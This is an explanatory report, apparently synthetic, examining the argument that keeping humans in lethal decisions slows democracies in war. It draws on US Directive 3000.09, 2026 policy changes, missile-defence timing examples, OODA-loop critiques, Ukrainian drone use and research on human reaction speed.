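# Human control of lethal decisions and the speed disadvantage it may cause democracies

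## The argument and the rules it is aimed at

Human control of lethal decisions means that a person, rather than a machine, decides whether to use deadly force. Software can now find a target, aim a weapon and fire it, and some air-defence systems do all of this when their crews switch them to automatic. Governments therefore have to decide how much of the decision to leave to a person. Much of the debate concerns law and ethics, such as whether a machine can distinguish a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible when it fails to.

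A separate argument concerns winning. Some strategists hold that a liberal democracy which requires a person to approve each lethal decision will lose to an opponent whose machines decide alone, a view that Frank Kendall put bluntly as US Air Force secretary. Set out in steps, the argument needs five premises:

1. Democracies keep a person in lethal decisions.
2. People make those decisions more slowly than machines do.
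3. Speed decides who wins.
4. Rivals will hand the decision to machines, or democracies believe that they are ready to.
5. No redesign of weapons or procedures wins back the lost time while leaving a person in real control.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If rivals also keep people in the decision, for instance, both sides are equally slow and neither gains an advantage. The fourth premise is unusual because it can affect what governments do even if it is false. A government convinced that its rival will delegate has a reason to delegate first, even if the rival had no plan to, and the rival is also guessing how far the democracy would go. Below, the report tests each premise against evidence. The first is the easiest to check because it concerns published rules, and it is less well supported than the argument assumes.

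### One ship and its defences

If six anti-ship missiles appeared together on a warship's radar 25 kilometres away, flying towards it at 300 metres a second, the crew would have about 83 seconds before they hit. An officer who needed 15 seconds to examine each missile and approve a shot at it would finish with the sixth at 90 seconds, after it had hit. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why missile defence comes up so often in this debate.

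A *human in the loop* must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. Radar and software track the six missiles, but the officer must approve each of the six engagements before an interceptor launches. A *human on the loop* watches while the ship's defences pick their targets and fire by themselves, and can stop them. With the *human out of the loop*, the machine selects and engages targets and no one can intervene. Whether a person is on or out of the loop depends on how much time they have to intervene, as well as on whether the system lets them. An officer with a stop button but only half a second to press it is formally on the loop but in practice out of it. A captain who switches the defences to automatic has *delegated* the decision, giving the machine authority to make it without case-by-case approval.

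US military doctrine defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Elliot Winter, a law lecturer at Newcastle University, quotes the definition in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. This definition covers the ship's defences on automatic even while an officer supervises them, so a weapon can be autonomous and still have a human on the loop. A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to approve. If the ship's computer only sorts the six missiles by time to impact and proposes an interceptor for each, it is a decision-support system, and the officer still decides. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which links sensor feeds, weapons platforms and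 algorithms for operators.

Some real systems are hard to classify. Winter counts the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, among fielded autonomous weapons. It tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically, but a gun that aims itself and needs a marine to fire it would not meet the definition he quotes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that "no one can agree" on what the term means. The disagreement matters most for software that does everything except fire. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, proposes treating an AI-run kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring much of what now counts as decision support under the rules for weapons.

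The *kill chain* is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. On the ship, it runs from the first radar contact through identification, tracking, choosing an interceptor and launching it to checking the radar again to see whether the missile is still there. Human approval is one of these steps, and it may or may not be the slowest. The *OODA loop* is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting described by the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd. The ship's crew observes radar returns, orients itself by working out that they are missiles and not airliners, decides, acts, and starts again with whatever the attacker does next. A kill chain follows a single target, whereas Boyd's cycle describes a contest in which each side reacts to the other. Claims that the faster side wins usually rest on the OODA loop.

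### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on human control of autonomous weapons rests on one document, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, and the current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The directive's central sentence requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

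The rule governs how weapons are designed and does not require anyone to approve each shot. The word "appropriate" lets the amount of judgment vary with the weapon and the setting. A captain can satisfy the rule with one judgment covering a whole engagement, by studying the threat, setting the ship's defences to automatic and staying ready to turn them off again. Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024) states that Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop for lethal force, though people often assume it does. The Aegis system on American warships and the Patriot batteries on land have long had fully automatic modes for threats too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

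Senior officials have described the policy in stronger terms than the directive uses. In the same article, Kendall calls it "meaningful human control", which requires a person to understand and be able to direct a use of force, not merely confirm it. The directive's policy statement does not contain that phrase. Loose wording like this probably explains some of the belief that the United States requires a person in every lethal decision.

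The directive does restrict autonomous weapons. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive the weapon, a second approval is required, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

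The weapon defending the ship against six incoming missiles does not need even that review. The directive exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed platform against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that the targets are objects and not people. The drafters seem to have had almost exactly this case in mind. The first premise is therefore false for the ship, because the rules permit the machine to fire in time.

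The directive does slow the development and purchase of some weapons, but the argument depends on delays in combat. A weapon that hunts for targets far from any ship or base, or one that picks out human beings, has to pass senior review twice, which takes time before a war. Once officials have approved the weapon, the review does not slow an engagement unless they required a person to confirm each strike. A critic could fairly complain that the United States will field such weapons late, but a shorter review would address that procurement delay without removing anybody from a decision to fire.

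The 2023 revision changed the directive less than its length suggests. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, with the addition of ethical principles for AI, a flowchart to help officials work out which weapons need senior review, and a working group to oversee the process. In the same report, Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities, called the revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive prohibits no particular weapon. The think tank CNAS (2023) compared the two versions line by line and found that the sentence about human judgment had not changed.

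Critics of autonomous weapons read the document in much the same way but are less satisfied with it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association objected that it again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. Their complaint also counts against the first premise, because a standard that vague is unlikely to constrain commanders enough to make them lose a war.

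Practice could still be stricter than the rule, because commanders may insist on approving strikes out of caution, habit or fear of the consequences of a mistake. No published text would record this. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The first premise may well describe how American forces usually behave when they attack, but their rules do not require that behavior, and a country can abandon a habit much faster than it can abandon a law.

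### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September. No report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, so as far as the public can tell, the 2023 version is still in force.

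The memorandum requires commanders to remain accountable for lawful use of AI. It also requires that the systems agencies adopt be "controllable", meaning that someone can keep track of what they do and "take corrective action" when necessary. This describes a person on the loop, and no provision in the public text requires human approval of individual strikes, although the president also ordered a classified annex that might contain more. The phrase "human oversight" occurs once, in a complaint that America's competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for it.

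Horowitz, who had left government by then, saw more continuity than change. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Nguyen, argues that an update was already coming and made sense given the pace of the technology, but concedes that its substance was unknown. Horowitz had helped produce the 2023 version, so he may be inclined to think its logic survives, but the memorandum's wording supports his view on accountability.

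Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, was more concerned. He wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June to ask what would protect troops and allies if the rewrite sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed "the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement" (Gallego, 2026). His worry was partly strategic. If an autonomous weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in that country, and an adversary might therefore try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into doing so. On that reasoning, the quick option also has a military disadvantage, which the five premises leave out.

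Congress has considered tighter rules. Bill text that circulated in June (U.S. Senate, 2026) would write standards for human judgment into law and require that operators be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves unlawfully or in unintended ways. The current directive exempts systems that are not weapons, so it largely does not cover software that only recommends targets. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. If the House language became law, the first premise would be closer to the truth.

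### A new command and two disputes

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. A four-star officer will lead it, and it will have "service-like authorities", the kind of powers that normally belong to the Army or the Navy, to spread autonomous and robotic equipment across the forces. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will set up its own component.

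The published details of the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command are mostly about buying drones, although its name suggests a decision to let machines choose. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports Hegseth's complaint that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", by which he meant acquisition. A follow-up memo of 30 November gives the command's approved mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive things with cheap ones. Vincent obtained the memo and, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), reported no change in it to who authorises a strike.

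The memo calls for a short timetable: talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027 and a first working capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the two officials running the project wrote that, failing that, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Even if nobody ordered a change in policy, large numbers of cheap drones would put pressure on human approval, because one operator cannot attend closely to hundreds of them.

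SecurityWeek and the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) also describe a difference over human control between Hegseth, who is pushing to expand military AI, and the more cautious Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command. At a special forces conference in Tampa in 2026, Bradley promised that there would "always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence", Task & Purpose reported. In January Hegseth had told an audience at SpaceX that the department would not employ AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", as quoted by Tech Jacks Solutions.

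The gap looks narrower in the quotations than in the headlines. Hegseth was talking about which software to buy, and in that remark he did not call for removing people from decisions to kill. Bradley said he could foresee AI determining which targets to hit, as long as people were confident that it would deliver violence only where they intended. He compared this to a stone from a sling, which the thrower must trust to go where he meant it to. A slinger makes his decision at the moment of release and has no control afterwards. If the comparison is taken literally, Bradley's "in the loop" may require little more than the directive's "appropriate levels" of judgment, and could even allow a weapon that finds its own target after launch.

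The quarrel with the AI company Anthropic was sharper. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", and Hegseth gave the company a deadline to grant full access or risk losing up to $200 million in contracts, according to Small Wars Journal's *What’s behind the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute?* (2026), relaying reporting by the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated the firm a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls these steps "unprecedented coercive actions". The June memorandum followed up by requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly flout its policies, and to ensure that no supplier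 can disable a system the military depends on.

The first premise has to account for the source of the restriction. Directive 3000.09 bans no weapon, and the outright bar on autonomous weapons was a term in a private company's contract that the government fought to remove. This does not establish that the Pentagon planned to put Anthropic's model in charge of firing. Vanessa Vos, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, told DW that the department wanted to move AI from intelligence work into selecting and engaging targets with drones, but a buyer may also demand every lawful use simply to avoid asking a supplier's permission later. Under either explanation, the American government in 2026 was defending its freedom to delegate lethal decisions to machines.

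### Britain and the NATO allies

British policy sounds stricter. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the main documents. The Ministry of Defence's rulebook on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, requires "appropriate human oversight", and the policy paper behind it, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's 2021 principles for AI in defence, revised in 2024 and shared by its European members, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

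Britain has thus adopted the more demanding phrase but qualified it with the same adjective the Americans use. Democracies also differ from one another. Australia was not among the 42 states that endorsed "meaningful human control" at United Nations talks in September 2025. These formulas commit governments to keeping a person answerable for what a weapon does, and the British one also commits them to keeping that person involved in some way that suits the circumstances. But the quoted wording would not require a Royal Navy captain with six missiles 83 seconds away to have an officer approve each interceptor.

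## How faster decisions are said to win battles

Asking a person to approve each strike takes time, but the delay loses a battle only if the enemy can use it. The usual explanation of how it would do so comes from Boyd's OODA loop.

### What the faster side gains

Suppose a gun crew fires a few shells and then drives away, never staying in one place for more than five minutes. An opponent's drone spots the gun as soon as it stops. The drone's operator reports the position, an analyst at headquarters works out what the drone has found, an officer approves a strike and a battery fires. If all of this takes eight minutes, including the shells' flight, the shells land at least three minutes after the gun has left. Headquarters finds the gun at its new position and starts over, but the shells again arrive too late. Both strikes miss because the process is too slow, even though each decision was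 right for the gun's position when the drone spotted it.

If headquarters cuts its cycle to four minutes, the shells arrive while the gun is still there. The gun crew must now either leave sooner, after firing fewer shells, or stay hidden and fire none. The faster side gains immediately by acting on fresher information, but Boyd's followers expect a larger gain to build up over several rounds. They think the slower side keeps responding to situations its enemy has already changed, and its picture of the battle becomes less accurate until its decisions stop making sense.

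Most of the benefit of speed comes from making the cycle shorter than the time the target stays put. Cutting it from eight minutes to six achieves nothing, because the gun has moved by then, and cutting it from four to two helps only a little. Approval is also only one step of the eight minutes. If the officer takes 30 seconds, removing the officer leaves a cycle of seven and a half minutes, which is still too slow to hit the gun. Anyone who blames human approval for a defeat has to show that approval, rather than the search, the radio or the flight of the shells, kept the cycle too long.

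### Kendall's warning and the "battlefield singularity"

Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, told the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023 that "if the human is in the loop, you will lose." According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he called time the critical parameter on the battlefield and said that AI would do more complicated things than people, more accurately and much faster. He accepted that people could supervise the machines, but added that "if you try to intervene you are going to lose." At the same forum General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, also called speed the changing character of war, but he wanted algorithms to help prepare decisions that humans would still make. Neither man seems to have given a figure for how much time a human decision adds.

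Kendall's reasoning had shifted by July 2026, when he spoke as a former secretary at a Mitchell Institute roundtable. According to Military Times, he said AI should be allowed to decide "who to kill" once it does so better than a person, as long as "you got to be confident of that". Most of his reasons concerned accuracy. He said machines do not get tired or frightened, and he could easily imagine an AI performing perfectly on an Army range where a rifleman must decide which pop-up targets to shoot.

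This is a different argument from the one he made in 2023. A machine that picks targets more accurately than a soldier would be useful even when nobody is in a hurry, so the new argument could hold even if speed turned out not to matter. But accuracy on a rifle range doesn't show that a machine can identify enemies, because somebody has already decided which silhouettes count as enemies. Confidence in the machine also has to come from testing, and in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its operational testing office to cut the office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. These figures appear in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a former Army aviation officer's survey of what slows the military's use of AI.

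A Chinese version of the speed claim dates from March 2016. Days after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published an article on how AI would change the rules of war. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, cites it for the idea of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for the human mind to follow. In her summary, commanders would then move from in the loop to on the loop. They would keep ultimate authority but take no part in each combat decision, while machines did most of the fighting. Western writers often quote this forecast as a warning, but even it leaves a human in charge of the machines. Kania connected the idea to Boyd's OODA loop in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, an essay published by The Strategy Bridge in June 2017. She wrote that if AI greatly speeds up the loop, there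 may come a point at which a human in it "becomes a liability".

AlphaGo won at Go by choosing better moves, not by reacting first, so its victory is poor evidence that faster decisions win battles. Go players take turns, see the whole board and play under a clock. The victory did give officers a reason to think that software might one day plan well.

Later Chinese work treats speed as one benefit among several. Jia and Wang (2020), two international relations scholars in Beijing, argue that AI accelerates the "Boyd cycle" and so helps a force gain the advantage. They also expect AI to make individual units more capable, to make uncrewed ones cheaper, and to let forces fight as decentralised networks that are harder to destroy. An army could gain much of this benefit while an officer still approved its strikes.

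### Eight missiles in thirty seconds

The claim that faster decisions win battles is easiest to support in missile defence. The earlier example of six missiles counted only the officer's time, but tracking and interception take time too. Suppose a ship's radar detects a faster missile, flying at 900 metres a second, when it is 27 kilometres away. The missile will arrive in 30 seconds. The ship's computer needs 8 seconds to establish a reliable track, and an interceptor needs 12 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves 10 seconds for a decision. An officer who takes 6 seconds to check the track and approve the shot has 4 seconds to spare.

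Now suppose eight missiles arrive together. The computer tracks them all at once, and the launchers can engage them all, but approving the eight shots in turn would take the officer 48 seconds. The officer approves the first shot 14 seconds after detection and would approve the second at 20 seconds. An interceptor has to launch within 18 seconds of detection to be of any use, so the ship stops one missile and the other seven get through.

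These figures are invented, but varying them shows what the result depends on. To approve eight shots separately within the window, the officer would have 1.25 seconds for each, hardly enough to read the label on the screen. An aircraft overhead that spotted the missiles at 61 kilometres would give the ship about 68 seconds, enough for all eight approvals at the original pace. A single approval for the whole salvo would take 6 seconds and fit the original window with no new equipment. The ship in this example is lost because the officer had to give a separate approval for each missile, which Directive 3000.09 does not require.

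Slower weapons leave much more time for human approval. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes nine minutes to cover the same 27 kilometres. With tracking and interception times unchanged, an officer able to concentrate for that long could approve more than 80 shots before the drone arrived.

### Software against fighter pilots

Air combat has produced the most direct contests between software and people. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning program, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator.

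The set-up favoured the software. It received exact data about its opponent's position, which a pilot has to work out by eye and from imperfect sensors. The aircraft fought at close range with guns only. The program took head-on shots that training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. In an article for CSIS, James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, groups the contest with computer games because its parameters were fixed in advance and its environment was controlled. In Boyd's terms, DARPA had done the observing for the program and left it little orienting to do.

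The Air Force has since put such software into a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. It first fought a crewed F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2023, and officials would not say who won, according to Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*. Kendall spent an hour in the X-62A's front seat on 2 May 2024. At one point the two jets chased each other in a circle, each trying to get into position to launch a missile. The opposing pilot had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. Kendall called the contest roughly even and thought a less experienced pilot would have lost. At the 2026 roundtable he said the software was already at least as good as the Air Force's best pilots at this kind of flying. He had been impressed that whenever the fight reached its minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, the AI pulled the aircraft back up and resumed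 the manoeuvre.

This is one passenger's impression of one flight, and the passenger was in charge of the service that was developing the software. It also supports the speed claim less than it seems to. If reaction time decided dogfights, a computer that responds in milliseconds should easily beat any human, yet an experienced pilot held it to a draw. Safety limits may have held the software back, but outsiders cannot tell without published scores from the flights.

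A European test in 2025 divided the work differently. The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German software company Helsing had an AI agent called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter in exercises at ranges beyond sight, including one flight against another Gripen. Saab said the software manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire. These few early flights, with a pilot on board, did not establish whether the software or a human pilot would win a real fight. They did show that a machine can do the flying, where fractions of a second count, without also deciding to kill. In July 2026, the US Air Force held its first live-fire test of one of the uncrewed jets it plans to fly beside its fighters, but this was a weapons test, so it adds little evidence on whether faster reactions win.

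### A fast loop with the wrong picture

Deciding faster helps a commander only if orientation, the second step of Boyd's loop, is roughly right. If the gun in the first example were an inflatable decoy, the mistake would lie in orientation, and a headquarters with a four-minute cycle would waste its shells twice as quickly as one with an eight-minute cycle. Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that the popular, simplified version of the loop leaves out most of Boyd's account of orientation. In Boyd's fuller diagram, orientation draws on culture, past experience and new information, and it shapes what people notice, decide and do.

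Deception is common enough for this to matter. Steckler describes Russian and Ukrainian forces using inflatable and plywood weapons, fake bunkers and heat-masking cloaks, and says that US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt the data an enemy's AI relies on. People can fall for decoys too, but an enemy who finds a trick that works on one copy of the software can use it on every copy until someone notices.

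Johnson reports that Boyd's critics see some use for the loop in air-to-air combat but very little in nuclear brinkmanship, civil wars or insurgencies. Boyd's defenders reply that he never intended it as a theory of victory at that level. Neither view fully supports the third premise, that speed decides who wins, because winning a war involves more than winning dogfights. Johnson's more useful rule is that automation tends to help when the information is good and the judgment required is precise and predictable. A radar track closing on a ship at 900 metres a second meets both conditions, but a column of tanks moving towards a border during a crisis may meet neither, because it could be part of an exercise, a bluff or an invasion.

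He also concludes, more broadly, that AI cannot effectively, reliably or safely complement humans in command decisions, let alone replace them. This is harder to accept because he was writing in 2022 about algorithms trained on fixed data for narrow tasks. The language models of 2026 can reason about situations they weren't trained on, and the US military already uses one in its targeting software. But a model that reasons better still needs an accurate picture of the enemy, so his point about orientation still holds.

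Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes a related argument from economics. Lindsay argues that commercial AI has succeeded because peaceful commerce gives it plenty of data, many chances to practise and a legal order that companies obey. A bank that screens card payments for fraud sees millions of them and soon learns which were fraudulent. An army fights rarely, against enemies who hide from it, and may never find out what it hit.

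Lindsay's historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down ballistic missiles, partly from space. Like Kendall, its supporters justified automation by how quickly the system would have to decide. Despite this urgent need for fast decisions, the project never got beyond research to a working defence. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from one of its advisory panels in 1985, argued that nobody could trust the software because nobody could test it under a real attack before it was needed. A warship's defences are easier to test because the navy can fire practice missiles at them.

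Parts of war "at machine speed" have arrived, although Lindsay joked that it is always ten years away. They have tended to arrive where his conditions hold. Steckler notes, for example, that visual navigation works best on high-flying aircraft, which can match what they see against abundant satellite imagery, while small drones near the ground have no comparable reference. Lindsay also warns that an advantage may not last. He grants that a drone swarm might quickly defeat a company of soldiers equipped as they are today, but he doubts that the company would stay unchanged.

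### One bottleneck in eight

If human approval were the main thing holding back a democracy's use of AI in war, it should stand out in a list of obstacles. Steckler's survey, which uses autonomous drones as its main example, sorts the obstacles facing the US military into eight groups:

1. Technical problems.
2. Cultural inertia.
3. Bureaucratic processes.
4. Political obstacles.
5. Industrial challenges.
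6. Testing and evaluation requirements.
7. Integration complexities.
8. Oversight constraints.

Only the eighth concerns people approving missions and strikes. The others mostly cause delays of months or years. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. The Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, first flew a year after the contract but took another six years to be cleared for operations. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. A rival that solved such problems sooner would gain far more time than the seconds or minutes an officer spends on approval.

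The number of obstacles does not show how much each one matters, however, and Steckler thinks oversight is likely to be the tightest bottleneck for armed autonomous systems. He also expects a major war to loosen most of the eight bottlenecks. Waiting for approval may be a disadvantage when a drone is circling over a target, though not when it is in a warehouse.

Steckler's figures suggest that much of the delay comes from the rules for approving strikes rather than from how fast officers think. Pilots who asked for clearance to strike reported waiting about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Steckler links the length of the wait to how permissive the setting was. Commanders could therefore shorten much of it by changing the rules of engagement, at some risk to civilians, and still keep a person in the loop. Crews acting in self-defence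 already skip the normal clearance process.

The 2026 war with Iran gives a rough test of what faster targeting achieves. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude to the Maven system raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the system could sustain 5,000 targets a day, then something later in the kill chain limited the pace of strikes. The limit could equally have been human approval or the supply of aircraft and bombs. Steckler judges that the faster strikes brought no strategic success, and compares them to the bombing of Vietnam, where the number of sorties was a poor measure of progress.

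### Why Ukraine's drones steer themselves

In Ukraine, software increasingly guides drones through the last part of an attack. The main reason is jamming rather than a need for faster decisions, so this is weaker evidence for the speed argument than it might seem. Both armies jam the signals that connect a drone to its pilot and to satellite navigation, so a drone that can finish the trip alone is more likely to arrive. With terminal guidance, the most common aid, a pilot selects the target and the software then holds the drone on course if the link fails.

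Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, five times as many drones would get through. The strikes were still imprecise, so a drone that reached its target did not necessarily destroy it. The estimate is also 21 months old, and Ukraine can test and approve a new uncrewed system in as little as two weeks, so the rate today could be much higher or lower.

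Fibre-optic cable is another remedy for jamming. A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a cable that carries the pilot's commands, which no jammer can block. The cable keeps a human steering until impact and does not shorten anyone's reaction time, so its growing use suggests that slow human reactions are not the main problem. Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells AI guidance modules at $300 per drone, said in January 2026 that the state of swarming was "overstated", and Steckler reports that every uncrewed system in use in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot.

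Jamming nevertheless makes human control harder to maintain. If a person had to approve each strike at the last moment, a drone would become useless as soon as it lost contact, however quickly that person could think. Approving the strike at launch, or when the pilot selects the target, avoids this problem if the target is a tank in plain view, but not if the drone is sent to search an area where nobody yet knows what is there.

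### How much time each decision allows

Missile defence gives a person the least time to decide, often seconds. A small attack drone that appears 300 metres from a vehicle and flies at 30 metres a second arrives in ten seconds, so the vehicle's crew has about as little time as the warship's. Against fast or sudden attacks in large numbers, defenders who need case-by-case approval can lose the engagement, and both speed premises hold. The premises are weaker against slow long-range drones that radar detects early.

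In air combat, some decisions allow more time than others. Controlling the aircraft in a close dogfight takes continuous corrections, so a machine's speed may be a large advantage. The decision that another aircraft is hostile can often come before the dogfight starts, and in fights beyond visual range a pilot may have tens of seconds or more to authorise a missile. The Gripen flights suggest that software can fly the aircraft while the pilot still decides whether to authorise the missile.

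Ground targets range from a missile launcher that will drive off in five minutes to a bridge that will still be there next week. An hour's wait for clearance would let the launcher escape but make no difference to a strike on the bridge. A military that wants to hit launchers has reason to shorten the wait for them, but no reason to drop human approval for all targets.

Campaign planning usually takes days or weeks. AI can draft and compare plans much faster than a staff can, and a side that replans every day may well outmanoeuvre one that replans every week. The commander's approval would take perhaps an hour of each planning cycle. Moving fuel, ammunition and troops takes far longer, and faster planning does not correct a mistaken view of what the enemy wants.

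Governments deciding whether to go to war have commonly had weeks or months. The main exception is warning of a nuclear attack, because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour and a president has only minutes to decide. In other cases, a leader who takes another day to find out whether tanks at the border are on exercise may lose some military advantage, but letting a machine respond within a second could start a war over an exercise.

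## Why human analysts fall behind

An officer who must approve a strike can spend minutes working out which of two buttons to press, mostly reading, comparing and asking questions, but pressing it takes a fraction of a second. The second premise, that people make lethal decisions more slowly than machines do, is hard to dispute, but it is less clear where in the kill chain people lose the time. If they lose it while preparing a decision, a military can give that work to software and still have a person decide.

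### Reaction time, memory and awareness

In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick measured how long people took to respond to one of several possible signals, and varied how many signals there could be. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of choices, a result that psychologists now call Hick's law:

T = a + b × log₂(n)

Here n is the number of equally likely choices, a is the response time when there is nothing to choose, and b is the extra time for each bit. A bit is the information that halves the number of possibilities, so picking one of eight takes three bits. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, the law implies that people process information at a constant rate however hard the task is. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate in such experiments at about five bits a second, so b is about 0.2 seconds. An officer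 who chooses among eight weapons instead of two therefore needs only 0.4 seconds more.

That is a small delay even in missile defence. But people in these experiments know every signal in advance and have learned the right response to each. An officer looking at a strange radar track has to work out what it is, which takes memory and attention.

Human analysts can keep track of only a few things at once. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on how human limits compare with those of machines, cites George Miller's classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind, give or take two. Experts get round part of this limit by grouping items into larger chunks, a finding that *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) traces to work by Chase and Simon in 1973. An experienced controller may see four aircraft flying together as one formation where a novice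 sees four separate tracks. People also struggle to do two things at once, whereas a ship's computer can follow eight incoming missiles together. Someone who has begun to respond to one signal needs a short interval before responding to another, and Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

Psychologists call an operator's grasp of events *situational awareness* and divide it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Each level takes time and depends on the one before. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness. Their understanding kept improving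 up to about seven seconds, after which more time helped less.

By that measure, the officer with 1.25 seconds for each of eight missiles has no useful awareness of any of them, while the officer with six seconds for a single missile has nearly the full benefit. Driving is only an analogy, which ARI uses because little research exists on weapons crews. An officer sorting airliners from missiles on a screen may well need longer than a driver looking at a familiar road, so it seems safer to treat three seconds as a lower bound.

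### Ten bits a second

In the broadest estimate of human speed, the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister reviewed measurements spanning most of a century and concluded that human behaviour runs at about ten bits a second. They count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about ten bits a second. Blindfolded Rubik's cube competitors reach a similar rate. One memorised a cube in about 5.5 seconds, and since a cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, that comes to about 12 bits a second.

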